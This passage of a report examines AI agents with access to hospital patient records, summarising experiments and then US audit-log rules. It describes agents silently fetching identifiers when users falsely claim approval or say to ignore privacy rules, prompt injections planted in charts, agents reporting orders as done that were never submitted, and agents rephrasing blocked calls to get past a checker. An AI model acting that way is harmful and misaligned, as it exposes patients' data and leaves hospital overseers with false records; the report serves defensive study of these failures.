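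The cases are also a skewed sample, because each became public for a reason that would not apply to most failures. The tool in Ontario emailed 65 people, Johns Hopkins had to notify thousands of patients, and OpenAI was searching its records because of a different incident.

None of these cases involves an agent failing inside a hospital's EHR. Their absence is weak evidence that such failures have not happened, because an agent that opened four wrong charts while looking for the right John Smith would not have sent an email alerting anyone to the error.

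## Experiments on agents that can read patient records

Experiments can measure how often agents fail, because researchers decide in advance what each task requires and record everything the agent fetches. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) ran 374,000 trials to see whether models fetch patients' identifiers that the task doesn't require. Other researchers have tested whether planted text can manipulate medical AI and whether agents write correct orders and notes.

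### How the silent access experiment worked

Lee and colleagues generated 100 synthetic patients and gave each a set of planted identifiers, including a name, a Social Security number and a phone number. If one of these appeared in a model's answer, the model must have fetched it.

The models had three tools. One returned ten kinds of identifier at once. The other two returned clinical information and laboratory results with the identifiers and dates removed. Each trial combined a patient with three other ingredients:

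- **A task.** Five of the nine tasks, such as staging kidney disease or checking for drug interactions, needed only clinical data. The other four, such as looking up a record number, needed an identifier.
- **A policy level.** The model's standing instructions told it to use every tool, contained no privacy policy, asked it to avoid identifiers unless strictly necessary, or set out a formal policy based on HIPAA's minimum necessary standard.
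- **A way of framing the request.** The user asked plainly, claimed to be a senior auditor, demanded a particular data format, claimed an emergency, told the model to ignore privacy rules, asked for the full record first, or claimed that every tool call already had approval.

Each model went through 22,000 trials for each wording of the prompts. Three models were tested with five wordings, and two with only one to save money.

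In each trial, the model first chose which tools to call, then wrote an answer from what they returned. It could not call the tools again while writing the answer. A program then searched the answer for the planted identifiers.

For the five tasks that needed no identifiers, the main measures were:

- **Call rate:** the share of trials in which the model called the identifier tool.
- **Silent access rate:** the share of trials in which the model called the tool but no planted identifier appeared in its answer.
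- **Silent share:** the silent access rate divided by the call rate. This is the share of unnecessary access that someone reading only the answers would miss.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, had a call rate of 24.4 percent and a silent access rate of 10.4 percent, so about 43 percent of its unnecessary calls left no identifier in the answer.

### Results by model

The table gives results, in percent, for the tasks that needed no identifiers. The first three columns of figures pool every policy level except the one that told models to use every tool, because unnecessary calls at that level partly reflect models following that instruction.

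| Model | Call rate | Silent access rate | Silent share | Silent access rate under the strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4 | 10.4 | 43 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8 | 9.8 | 52 | 6.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5 | 5.5 | 52 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | about 90 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | none to count | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 made no unnecessary calls, even when instructed to use every tool. GPT-5.5 made unnecessary calls in 20.9 percent of trials under that instruction, in about 0.5 percent with no policy, and in none with either privacy policy.

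Only one framing in seven was a plain request, so the averages for the other three models do not describe ordinary use. When the user asked plainly, these models called the identifier tool in 0.3 to 1.3 percent of trials, and they never did so silently when their instructions contained a privacy policy. Even at these rates, a hospital's agents would fetch identifiers unnecessarily 15 to 65 times a day if they carried out 5,000 such tasks daily (an invented figure).

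The extra data did not clearly improve the answers. A separate model graded them on a four-point scale, with no indication of which ones had involved the identifier tool, and the average scores were about the same with and without it. The grading could have missed a small benefit, because a second model often gave the same answers different grades.

An agent that avoids unnecessary calls can also skip necessary ones. At the middle policy level, where its instructions were to avoid identifiers unless strictly necessary, Claude Opus 4.8 failed to make 15.4 percent of the calls its tasks required. A clerk who asked such an agent for a patient's insurance number would sometimes not get it, and might then ask the hospital to loosen the policy for everyone.

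Breach records led to the prediction that an agent with broad access would read more than its task needs. The experiment supports this for three models, mostly when the user pushed for it, but counts against it for Claude Opus 4.8, so broad access evidently does not make excess reading inevitable. The extra data always belonged to the patient the task was about, so the experiment does not measure how often agents open another patient's chart, which is a more serious error.

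### When the user claims to have approval

An unsupported claim that every tool call had been approved had the largest effect, raising the three models' call rates to between 43 and 76 percent. These figures again exclude the policy level that required them to use every tool.

The strictest policy reduced this effect but did not remove it. Under that policy, Qwen3.6-Plus silently accessed identifiers in 191 of the 500 trials in which the user claimed approval. GPT-OSS-120b never did so when the user claimed approval, but it did in 38 of the 500 trials in which the user told it to ignore privacy rules.

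Lee and colleagues describe a trial in which Qwen3.6-Plus had to stage a patient's kidney disease. Its written reasoning cited the policy's restriction on the identifier tool but treated the user's instruction as overriding the policy. The model called the tool and gave an answer that contained no identifiers, so a reviewer who saw only the answer would have had no reason to suspect anything.

Emergency override for staff has a similar weakness. The results also make it more plausible that staff could snoop through an agent, since a worker with no right to see a record could claim to have that right. The remedy is to store approvals in the software around the model, where the text of a request cannot create an approval.

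### Checking each call before it runs

Instructions alone did not stop all unnecessary access, so Lee and colleagues also tested a checker between the agent and its tools. When the agent proposes a tool call, the checker reads the user's request, the policy, the tool's description and the agent's reasoning, but not the patient's data, and then allows or blocks the call.

Three checkers judged the same set of 5,188 calls, which DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest policy. The set contained 1,356 unnecessary calls and 3,832 necessary ones.

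| Checker | Unnecessary calls allowed | Necessary calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, checking its own calls | 12 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 22 |
| Fixed rule based on the type of task | 0 | 0 |

In trials that needed no identifiers, the rate of silent access fell from 3.7 percent without a check to almost zero with any of the three checks.

These results are an upper bound on what a hospital could expect. The researchers had labeled each task as needing identifiers or not, and they gave the checkers the same criterion they had used for the labels. The fixed rule looked up the label, so it could not make a mistake. In a hospital, the right answer would often be unclear. For example, if a doctor asks why a patient keeps missing appointments, two clinicians might disagree about whether the agent needs the social worker's notes.

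The test also left out what an agent does after a refusal. Like OpenAI's experimental model in Australia, a hospital's agent might look for a way around the refusal, for example by rephrasing a blocked call until the checker allows it. Lee and colleagues recommend recording every refusal and giving staff a logged way to override it, because people tend to work around a block that has no exceptions.

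If a hospital knows the type of task in advance, it doesn't need a second model as a checker. For example, it can leave out the identifier tool when the agent is staging kidney disease. A checking model is useful only when the software has to infer the purpose from free text, and using one adds delay and may involve sending the request to another company.

### From synthetic patients to real charts

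The experiment's clean separation of identifiers from clinical data is its least realistic feature. Real clinic notes mix the two, and no rule about an identifier tool would keep them apart.

The tool's description also included a warning that access was restricted, even in the trials with no privacy policy. Models might make more unnecessary calls in a hospital whose tools lack this warning. However, the experimental tools answered every request, whereas a real EHR would block some.

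The comparison between companies' models is tentative because Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were tested with only one wording of the prompts, and the models had different settings for how much to reason. All five models were tested in May and June 2026, and newer ones have since replaced the two that did best. The rates are already out of date, but the method would work on any model.

Finally, the pressure in these trials came from the user. The experiment did not test instructions hidden in the patient's record.

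### Prompt injection in a patient's chart

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) explains prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions planted in text it reads, as a problem of authority. The writer of a web page has the right to decide what it contains, but not to redirect an agent that reads it. Injection succeeds when the model mistakes control over the page's content for authority over the agent.

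Many people can add text to a patient's chart. Patients send messages through the hospital's website, other clinics fax letters, and outside laboratories attach comments to results. They all have legitimate reasons to supply information but no authority to tell the hospital's agent which records to open. A clinician who read a strange instruction in a faxed letter would probably ignore it or call the sender.

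*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, the surrounding system should make it impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action. One way to do this is to have the agent fix its list of tool calls before it reads anything. A planted sentence then cannot add a call to the list, though it can still change what the agent writes.

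The principle is hard to apply in a hospital because much of the chart comes from outside. An agent that could never act after reading an outside letter would be safe, but it could not order a test that an outside cardiologist recommended. A compromise is to let the agent draft the order and require a clinician to sign it. That works only if the clinician reads the draft, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions.

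### How often manipulation succeeded

The highest success rate for prompt injection comes from a test of chatbots that gave medical advice. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between patients and three inexpensive commercial models, half with a planted instruction and half without. The instructions were meant to produce an unsafe recommendation, such as an opioid for a tension headache. The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 conversations with a planted instruction (94.4 percent) and in 4 of the 108 without one.

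The researchers then tested three flagship models of the time on their most dangerous scenario, in which the chatbot recommends thalidomide to a pregnant patient. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five.

These rates don't carry over directly to an agent that reads charts. The chatbots had no access to patient records or tools. The researchers also inserted their text into the patient's own message, as malicious software in a web browser might. A model has more reason to follow text that seems to come from its user than to follow a line in an old scanned letter.

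*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) describes an experiment closer to hospital work. Kearns used synthetic patient records to test an application in which AI agents write reports on hospital visits. In the original design, a single agent had every tool and all the data. In the redesign, each of several agents received only the data and tools for its part of the job, and the application blocked any call to a tool that was not on the agent's list.

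Kearns planted text in the free-text fields that staff fill in and in a library of reference X-rays that the agent searches. Kearns tested each of five small models on all 40 attacks, 20 per location, under both designs. The table gives the number of successful attacks.

| Aim of the attack | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Change the Covid-19 diagnosis, through free-text fields | 23 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
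| Change the Covid-19 diagnosis, through the X-ray library | 24 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Disclose patient data or hidden instructions | 9 of 70 | 3 of 70 |
| Make the agent use a tool | 7 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Replace the report with other text | 10 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

Limiting the agent's access worked well against attacks that depended on it. Seven attacks disclosed patient records under the original design, and none did under the redesign. The redesign stopped seven tool-use attacks. In six of them, the model still attempted the forbidden call, but the list of permitted tools blocked it. This fits the lesson from the staff cases that an account should have no more access than the job requires.

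A third kind of attack, which altered requests as they traveled from the user's browser to the server, succeeded in 59 of 100 trials under the original design. The redesign assembled the requests on the server instead, so users could no longer alter them.

Narrow permissions did little to stop attacks that planted a false diagnosis in the free-text fields. The agent had to read those fields and state a diagnosis, so these attacks needed no extra access. The most persistent attacks presented their instruction as a clinician's judgment, as a legitimate note would. A filter that screened text for signs of injection was responsible for stopping at most 6 of the 43 attacks that failed only under the redesign.

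Kearns suggests having ordinary software write the result of the X-ray analysis into the report after the model has finished, so that planted text cannot change the result. This approach is sensible for a number or a yes-or-no result, though Kearns did not test it. It would not help with conclusions that exist only in the notes.

Kearns ran each attack only once per model, scored all the results alone and grouped the attacks by aim after seeing the outcomes, so the exact rates are unreliable. The difference between attacks aimed at disclosing records and those aimed at changing diagnoses is still large enough to take seriously.

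Better models may not solve the problem. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which tests agents against attacks in medicine and other fields, found that newer models were better at clinical work but their security was largely unchanged. Training models specifically to resist injection may help more. *SecPO* (2026) describes one such method and gives examples from the same platform. In one, a model trained with an earlier method followed the planted text and ordered an unnecessary MRI scan, while the SecPO model reached a diagnosis without an expensive test. The examples were selected, so they show that the failure occurs but not how often.

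Breach records contain almost nothing about prompt injection, but phishing, as in the Xsolis breach, also manipulates its target through text. This similarity suggests that attackers will try injection once agents have access worth exploiting. Phishing is a poor guide to how often they will succeed, because training staff to distrust emails does not protect a model.

### Wrong orders and notes

The wrongful changes in breach reports are mostly information filed in the wrong patient's record, so that error is the closest match between the reports and the experiments in which agents write to records. *Clinical Agents Fail Silently on Patient Identity*, by Klang and colleagues, tested whether agents notice mismatched patient identities. The preprint, *Clinical Agents Don't Care*, describes a test environment built from real emergency department data, in which agents had to copy diagnosis codes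 from the heading of a visit into a patient's record. According to a review, *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology*, the agents copied the codes accurately but put them in the wrong patients' records. When the researchers changed one digit of a record number, the agents missed the change in nearly all cases.

Ordinary software could catch many such mismatches by comparing the record number and birth date before saving anything, but not when both belong to another patient with the same name.

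The experiments on orders study failures that rarely appear in breach reports. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, ran two openly available models on 315 tasks in a simulated record system, such as checking a patient's potassium level and ordering potassium if it was low. Each model attempted every task twice, making 1,260 runs. A program that checked each step found at least one problem in 25 percent of the runs. The most common problems were missing laboratory checks, incorrect orders and actions that the agent reported as done but never submitted.

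That figure is not the rate of hidden errors, because the benchmark's own grader rejected more than half of the runs. Of the 587 runs it accepted, the stricter program found a problem in only nine. In those nine, the agent was right not to order anything but had not looked up the result that would justify the decision. A hospital, however, has no answer key for identifying failed runs.

Ghafouri also inserted known errors into correct runs to test whether other models could find them. When given only the final answer, these models could not tell faulty runs from correct ones and flagged 56 percent of the correct ones. An agent can order ten times the right dose of potassium and still give the same final answer. As with silent access, the final answer doesn't reveal the error, but here the consequence is a wrong treatment.

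The reviewers did much better when they could see each tool call and the record system's replies. When they also saw the agent's reasoning, they flagged faulty runs 75 percentage points more often than correct ones. Adding the reasoning did not improve their overall performance, however, and it made them worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a value. A majority vote of six reviewers, combined with the step-checking program, caught 97 percent of the inserted errors.

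If errors were rare, many warnings from even a good reviewer would be false. Ghafouri estimates that if 1 percent of runs contained an error, only a quarter of the best single reviewer's warnings would be correct.

A single successful test is also weak evidence of what an agent will do next time. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave two small models the same tasks five times with identical inputs. They also varied a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. At the more random setting, the larger model's orders differed between runs on all 43 tasks for which it ordered anything. On 26 of them it placed an order in some runs but not in others, and on 28 it recorded a different code, value or dose between runs.

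Stronger models might be much more consistent. The larger model passed only 18 percent of its runs at that setting, and neither model changed the substance of its orders on a task it passed every time. The result matters most for hospitals that run small models on their own computers to keep patient data in-house. If such an agent places a wrong order, repeating the request may not reproduce the error, so investigators would need a record of the original run.

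Some orders in this experiment went to an address that the record system would have rejected. The benchmark still sent the agent a success message, because it does not save orders. A real system would return an error, which might let the agent correct itself. Because no orders were saved, neither experiment on orders shows how many mistakes would have reached a patient's chart.

Agents that deal with patients can act without permission as well as make mistakes. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) tested agents on tasks such as booking appointments and refilling prescriptions. Weaker agents often acted before the patient had confirmed, and some reported actions they had never carried out. If an agent falsely reports a refill, the patient may go without the medicine. Stronger agents rarely invented actions, but they still skipped confirmations and passed on results without checking them against the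 patient's request.

Evidence from products already in use comes from AI scribes, which write notes but usually have fewer tools than an agent. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes from three scribes and found about 49 distinct errors in which the software had invented part of a patient's identity. One patient gave his name as John Smith, and the note described him as a 32-year-old woman. In another error, a scribe replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps with a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.

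The scribes had no access to patient records. Connecting them to the EHR would probably prevent many of the invented identities, but the wrong drug is more worrying in a connected system. An agent that later reads the note would find no obvious sign of the error and could copy it into a medication list or an order.

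## What the audit-log rules require

Researchers could find silent access and missing orders in their experiments because they had recorded every tool call. A hospital investigating its own agent has only what its systems logged at the time. The HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals and their vendors to log activity but lets them decide what to record. A separate federal program that certifies EHR software specifies what a log entry must contain, but its list omits much of what would explain an agent's behavior.

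### Five duties under HIPAA

The Security Rule is the part of HIPAA that covers PHI in electronic form. Five of its requirements affect logs.

| Duty | Where | What the organization must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit controls | 45 CFR 164.312(b) | Have mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems that contain or use electronic PHI | Which events to record, and in what detail |
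| Review of system activity | 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D) | Regularly review records such as audit logs and access reports | How often, how many entries, and who does it |
| Unique user identification | 164.312(a)(2)(i) | Assign a unique name or number for tracking each user | What form it takes and, arguably, whether programs get one |
| Authentication | 164.312(d) | Verify that a person or entity seeking access is the one claimed | The method, such as a password, badge or token |
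| Documentation | 164.316(b) | Keep policies and other required records for six years | Arguably, how long to keep raw logs |

HIPAA does not define "regularly" as a specific frequency. When HHS issued the rule in 2003, it explained that each organization should use its own risk analysis to decide how intensively to audit. One hospital might check a random sample of entries each month and another might run software that scores every access overnight, and both could comply. A hospital that never reviews its logs violates the rule, as OCR's settlements over this failure show.

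The audit-control requirement covers more than the EHR. When an agent summarizes a chart, the connector that translates its tool calls and the server that assembles text for the model both handle PHI, so both need some way of recording activity. But the rule doesn't specify which fields a log must contain. If a connector's log showed only that it sent 4,000 requests on Tuesday, a hospital could still argue that the log recorded activity, even though it would be useless for investigating one wrong chart.

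The identity requirements fit people better than programs. The Security Rule defines a user as "a person or entity with authorized access", and HIPAA's definition of a person does not mention software, but the access-control standard covers "persons or software programs". A hospital therefore has to decide which programs may open records, but it is less clear that each program needs its own identifier. If three agents share one service account, the log doesn't show which of them opened a chart. OCR could reasonably object that this defeats the purpose of tracking users, though the rule's wording gives that objection limited support.

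Authentication has a similar limit. A valid access token shows only that the software holds the right credential, not that a doctor asked for the chart or that the software is the agent to which the hospital issued the token. The intruder who used Drift's stolen tokens would have passed this kind of check.

### How long a hospital must keep its logs

It is debatable whether the six-year rule covers raw logs. The rule applies to written policies and to the record of any action, activity or assessment that the Security Rule requires an organization to document. On a broad reading, an audit log is such a record, because the audit-control standard requires systems to record activity. On a narrower reading, the hospital must keep records of its reviews for six years, such as who checked the log in March and what they found, but can delete the log itself sooner.

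The narrower reading seems closer to the text, since the audit-control standard requires a mechanism but does not mention keeping the logs it produces. Relying on that reading is still risky, because OCR can seek penalties for up to six years after a violation and misuse can take a long time to surface. Police told Montefiore about its employee's thefts almost two years after they ended. A hospital that deleted its logs after 12 months would no longer have had any from the period of the thefts.

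Agents make it more tempting to delete records early. A log entry is a line of text, but a transcript of one agent task can include everything the agent read, which may be hundreds of pages. Storing millions of these transcripts for six years costs money and creates another large collection of patient data for someone to steal. A hospital might sensibly keep the short entries for six years and the transcripts for much less, but HIPAA gives no guidance on which records it can delete sooner.

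### Logs that the vendor holds

The Security Rule has applied directly to business associates since 2013, so a company that runs an agent on hospital charts must have its own audit controls, review its own system activity and authenticate anyone who gets access. The same duties apply to its subcontractors, including an outside model provider.

The hospital's contract must require the vendor to report any security incident it becomes aware of, including unauthorized access. The vendor must also supply information the hospital needs to answer certain patient requests, and open its books and practices to HHS. These requirements don't give the hospital a right to the vendor's logs. The vendor can satisfy HIPAA by keeping records, reviewing them itself and reporting what it considers an incident.

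The vendor often has the only copy of the most useful record, which contains the question, the tool calls and the text that came back, so a hospital has to negotiate for access to it. The contract should specify what the vendor records, how long it keeps the records, and how quickly the hospital can get them. A large hospital system can probably insist on these terms, but a small rural hospital may have to take the standard contract.

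HIPAA imposes no logging duty at all on the maker of a consumer chatbot that has no contract with the hospital.

### What patients can find out

Under 45 CFR 164.528, patients can ask a hospital for an accounting of disclosures of their health information over the previous six years. For each disclosure, the hospital must give the date, the recipient, a short description of the information and usually the purpose. It has 60 days to respond and can extend the deadline once by 30 days. The first request in any 12 months is free.

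A patient would learn very little about an agent from the accounting of disclosures. A disclosure means giving information to someone outside the organization, so the accounting does not list a clerk who reads her chart or an agent that the hospital runs on its own computers. Sending the chart to a vendor's agent is a disclosure, but the hospital may leave out disclosures for treatment, payment and health care operations (a broad category that includes quality checks and general administration). Those purposes cover nearly everything hospitals want agents to do.

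Improper disclosures belong in the accounting. When a worker uploads a file of patient data to an unapproved AI tool, as happened at Loma Linda, the exemption does not apply, and the upload should appear there if the hospital knows about it.

Congress tried to give patients more information about disclosures in the 2009 HITECH Act, which told HHS to end the exemption for treatment, payment and operations when the disclosure goes through an EHR. In 2011 HHS proposed an "access report" that would go further and list everyone who had opened a patient's electronic record, including the hospital's own staff. Hospitals objected that this would be expensive and that few patients had asked for such lists. In 2018 HHS announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal.

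The report would have been an easy way to review logs, since a patient recognizes her neighbor's name faster than any software could. It would work less well for agents, because an entry such as "Chart-Agent-01, 212 times" means nothing to her unless the hospital can also name the person behind each request.

*HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a newer privacy rule speeds up patients' access to their records by setting a 15-day deadline, and provides for free transfers to health apps. This right of access covers the chart, which generally doesn't include the log of who opened it.

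### What certified software must record

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification program for EHR software. Developers take part voluntarily, but Medicare pays hospitals less if they don't use certified systems, so nearly all hospitals buy them. Three of the program's criteria, all in 45 CFR 170.315, deal with audit logs:

- **(d)(2), auditable events and tamper-resistance.** The software must record actions on health information by default. It must not be able to change, overwrite or delete those entries, and it must be able to detect whether anyone has altered the log.
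- **(d)(3), audit reports.** A user must be able to produce a report for a chosen period and sort it by the required fields.
- **(d)(10), auditing actions on health information.** This is a shorter version of (d)(2) for some products, without the requirement to detect alterations.

Both (d)(2) and (d)(10) take their list of fields from ASTM E2147-18, a technical standard for health care audit logs approved in May 2018. ONC requires only six of the subsections in the standard's section 7. The information that an entry must hold under these subsections and ONC's own rules includes:

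- the date and time, from a synchronized clock
- the patient
- the user
- the type of action, such as an addition, deletion, change, query, printout or copy
- the category of data involved, such as test results or pharmacy data

The software must also log changes to a user's privileges. According to ONC, these include creating an account, changing its role and disabling it. A hospital can therefore find out when it gave an agent's account wider access and whether anyone disabled the account.

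HIPAA leaves unclear whether a user can be software. For certified products, ONC's guidance on (d)(2) states that a user can be a software program or service that interacts directly with the product. An agent that connects through the EHR's interface fits that description, so its actions belong in the log like any other user's.

The rules require only modest detail when a user reads data. In ONC's example, the log has to show that the user accessed a medication list, but not which medicines were on it. The log should be detailed enough to show whether someone opened data with special legal protection, such as some addiction treatment records.

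ONC expects much more detail about changes than about reads. The log must support a "forensic reconstruction" of the sequence of changes to a patient's chart, meaning that someone can identify the information before and after each change. The log can include a description or a link to the earlier version. If an agent replaces a potassium dose of 20 with 200, the hospital should be able to recover both numbers and the time of the change. If the agent only reads the dose, the hospital may learn only that it opened the medication list.

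The criteria also cover only the certified product. Exporting or downloading a chart from within the EHR counts as a copy, and the log must show it. Copying text with Windows' copy and paste functions doesn't count, because those functions are outside the EHR. The same limit presumably applies to an agent vendor. The EHR logs the query that sends data out, but ONC's list of fields doesn't cover what the vendor's software then does with the data, such as storing it, rereading it, or passing it to another model.

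### A sample entry

Suppose a nurse asks an agent for a patient's latest potassium result. The agent runs on a service account, and its tool returns two years of lab results. An entry that met ONC's requirements could look like this invented example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and time | March 3, 2027, 10:42:07 |
| User | CHART-AGENT-01 |
| Patient | Record number 4471902 |
| Action | Query |
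| Data | Laboratory results |

The next table compares this entry with what an investigator would want to know. "Required" means the certification criteria call for the fact. "Optional" means no rule requires it, but AuditEvent, FHIR's standard format for audit records, has a place for it. "Absent" means no rule requires it and AuditEvent has no specific field for it.

| Fact | What the sample entry shows | Status |
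|---|---|---|
| Person who made the request | Nothing | Required if the agent uses that person's login; otherwise optional |
| Agent | The account name | Required if the agent has its own account; otherwise optional |
| Version of the agent and its model | Nothing | Absent |
| Task | Nothing | Optional, as a purpose or reason for access |
| Tool call | "Query" | Type of action required; exact query optional |
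| Data returned | "Laboratory results" | Category required; list of individual results optional |
| Instruction the agent followed | Nothing | Absent |

The log may name only the nurse or only the agent, depending on whose account the agent used. AuditEvent can record both, because it allows several participants in one event and can mark which of them made the request. But it does so only if the hospital's software fills in those fields, which the certification criteria don't require.

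The missing model version matters because vendors update models often. If an agent opened the wrong chart in March and the vendor replaced the model in April, a test of the current product might not reproduce the fault. A hospital could work out the version from the vendor's release dates if every customer got the update on the same day.

The instruction that led to an agent's query is the hardest thing to recover later. If a sentence planted in a faxed letter made the agent fetch something else, the EHR's log would show the extra query but not what prompted it. To find the cause, an investigator needs the text the model was working from, and the EHR never had all of that text.

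Even the entry's last field would be identical if the tool had returned only the one potassium result the nurse wanted. So a hospital could not use entries like this to measure how much an agent reads beyond what its tasks require.

### The plan to drop the audit criteria

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria, in a rule known as HTI-5. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists all 13 privacy and security criteria for removal, including the three on audit logs and others on access control, emergency access and multi-factor authentication. The removals would have taken effect when the final rule did.

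The argument for this was that the criteria were no longer needed. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC reasoned that these functions are already widespread or that HIPAA requires them anyway. An article in the National Law Review similarly interpreted ONC as caring no less about safeguarding data than before. Drummond Group, in *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification*, expected the program to focus on the 19 criteria that ONC proposed to leave unchanged, none of which dealt with audit logs.

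The appeal to HIPAA is weak for audit logs. HIPAA requires hospitals to record activity but doesn't require entries to identify the patient or the type of data. Without the certification criteria, hospitals would still have had to keep logs, but no federal rule would have required their software suppliers to build logs with any particular content. Existing products would presumably have kept the feature for years, since removing it also takes work. New products, including AI products, were the greater risk because their makers could have decided that a less detailed log was good enough.

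Commenters made much the same case, according to an investor newsletter, *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026). Providers warned that they would have to check for themselves whether a product had these functions, and that developers might drop the functions to save money. Small and rural providers worried most, because they have the least power to negotiate such features into a contract.

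ONC released the final rule on October 26, 2026. It removes 14 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 as they were. Gayed reports that HHS dropped its plan to remove the 13 privacy and security criteria after most commenters opposed it. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, also reports that the rule keeps the privacy and security requirements. The audit criteria are three of those 13, so they should remain in force.

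These press accounts don't quite match a STAT article, cited by Gayed, that described the 14 removed criteria as covering security, privacy and transparency. The article may have been referring to the "security tags" that mark parts of a record as sensitive. The proposal would have removed those too, but ONC numbers them separately from the 13. ONC has also published a table of the final removals and revisions, but it is only a fact sheet. The regulation published in the Federal Register determines whether the wording of an audit criterion has changed.

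Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, and a few parts on January 1, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

The rule does remove one set of requirements aimed at AI. Since 2023, ONC's rules had called for certified products with predictive tools to show clinicians a "model card" with details such as the data used to train and test the model. Pennic reports that developers no longer have to build or update these displays, or undergo certification audits of how they monitor a model's performance over time. Model cards describe a model in general and do not record what it did to a particular chart, so removing them does not weaken the logs. But federal certification now requires less information about the AI in an EHR, just as hospitals are connecting more of it.

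### Interfaces that can write

ONC expects agents to use certified systems. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), describes a future in which developers combine FHIR with newer standards such as the Model Context Protocol. ONC also plans to favor FHIR interfaces that "move beyond read-only interactions" and to expand the data available through them. These plans are for later rules and do not yet require anything of developers.

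If agents write data through an interface, more of what they do would fall under the stronger half of the logging rules, because ONC already expects the log to identify data before and after a change. The Model Context Protocol, however, could make agents harder to trace, because a connector that uses it may serve several of them. If the connector sends all of their queries under one account, the EHR's log will name the connector, and only the connector's own log can show which agent made each query. The current criteria were not written for that arrangement, and they don't require a connector outside the certified product to keep such a log.

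### The proposed Security Rule

HHS has also proposed the largest revision of the Security Rule since 2003. It published the proposal in January 2025 and now projects a final version for July 2027. The proposal would make several changes that affect logs:

- Organizations would have to give a unique identifier to each technology asset as well as each user. The term includes software, so three agents could no longer share one identity.
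- They would have to record activity in relevant systems in real time, including creating, accessing, changing, copying and deleting electronic PHI.
- They would have to monitor that activity in real time and alert staff to signs of unauthorized access.
- Their reviews would have to cover the activity of technology assets as well as people.
- They would have to set a retention period for these records in their written policies, and test their logging controls at least once a year.

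These changes would settle whether software needs its own identity and weaken the case that a hospital may keep logs only from the EHR. But the proposal does not list the fields a log must contain. An organization would have to record enough to understand what happened, and a hospital and OCR could disagree about whether that includes the model's version or the instruction it followed. The proposal would also let each organization set its own retention period, which suggests that HHS does not read the existing six-year rule as covering every raw log.

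In the proposal's discussion of AI, HHS wrote that it would expect organizations to list AI software that handles electronic PHI in their technology inventory and include it in their risk analysis. This suggests how OCR thinks about AI, but it is commentary on a rule that isn't final, and it predates most hospital agents. HHS didn't specify whether to store prompts, how to identify the person behind a request, or how often to review an agent's activity.

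If HHS issues the final rule in July 2027 as planned and keeps the proposed compliance period, most organizations would have until about March 2028 to comply. The final rule could be narrower than the proposal. Hospital groups have urged HHS to withdraw the proposal, and the HTI-5 rule changed considerably after comments.

### Flexible or prescriptive rules

Flexible rules stay useful longer than detailed lists. The audit-control standard is a single sentence from 2003, and it applies without amendment to an AI agent's connector, which nobody imagined at the time. If HHS had written a detailed list for AI in 2023, it would probably have covered chatbots that answer one question at a time, with no field for tool calls. Hospitals also differ in what they can afford. HHS estimated that the proposed Security Rule would cost about $9 billion in its first year, though logging is only a small part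 of that.

Privacy is also a reason to limit what hospitals must log. Requiring them to store every prompt and all returned data would create a second copy of much of the chart, which for some hospitals could be a bigger risk than the agent.

When the rules are flexible, the people who choose what a log records are rarely the ones who suffer when it records too little. A vendor saves money by recording less, and the hospital discovers the gap only when it has to investigate, which is too late to add a field. However careful its risk analysis was, the hospital also can't log a fact that its software never passes on, such as the name of the nurse behind a service account. A federal requirement can make vendors record and pass on such facts, which hospitals can't easily do on their own. Small providers made a similar point to ONC about the audit criteria.

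The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because some facts are much easier to record than others. The names of the person and the agent, and the model's version, take up a few dozen characters, and these categories are unlikely to become outdated. Requiring them would add little burden. Full transcripts are bulky and sensitive, so the case for leaving the details to each organization is much stronger for them.

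A shared reference number could connect the EHR's log entries to the vendor's transcripts. The agent's software would give each task a number and send it with every query, so the EHR could store the number in its log and the vendor could store it with the transcript. An investigator who found a strange entry could then request the matching transcript, and the hospital would not have to copy prompts into the EHR. Web software has long used such numbers to trace faults across systems, but neither HIPAA nor the certification criteria require one.

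## Whether the required logs would reveal each kind of failure

Memorial Healthcare System kept logs but did not review them regularly, and someone used a former office worker's login there every day for a year. Having a log is therefore only the start. It reveals a failure in time to matter only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

- **Recorded:** did a system write down the event?
- **Traced:** can an investigator connect the entry to both a person and an agent?
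- **Flagged:** would a reviewer, or the software that picks entries for review, notice it?
- **In time:** would that happen soon enough to limit the harm?

Federal rules deal mainly with recording and only in part with tracing, and they leave most of the rest to each hospital.

### How hospitals choose entries to review

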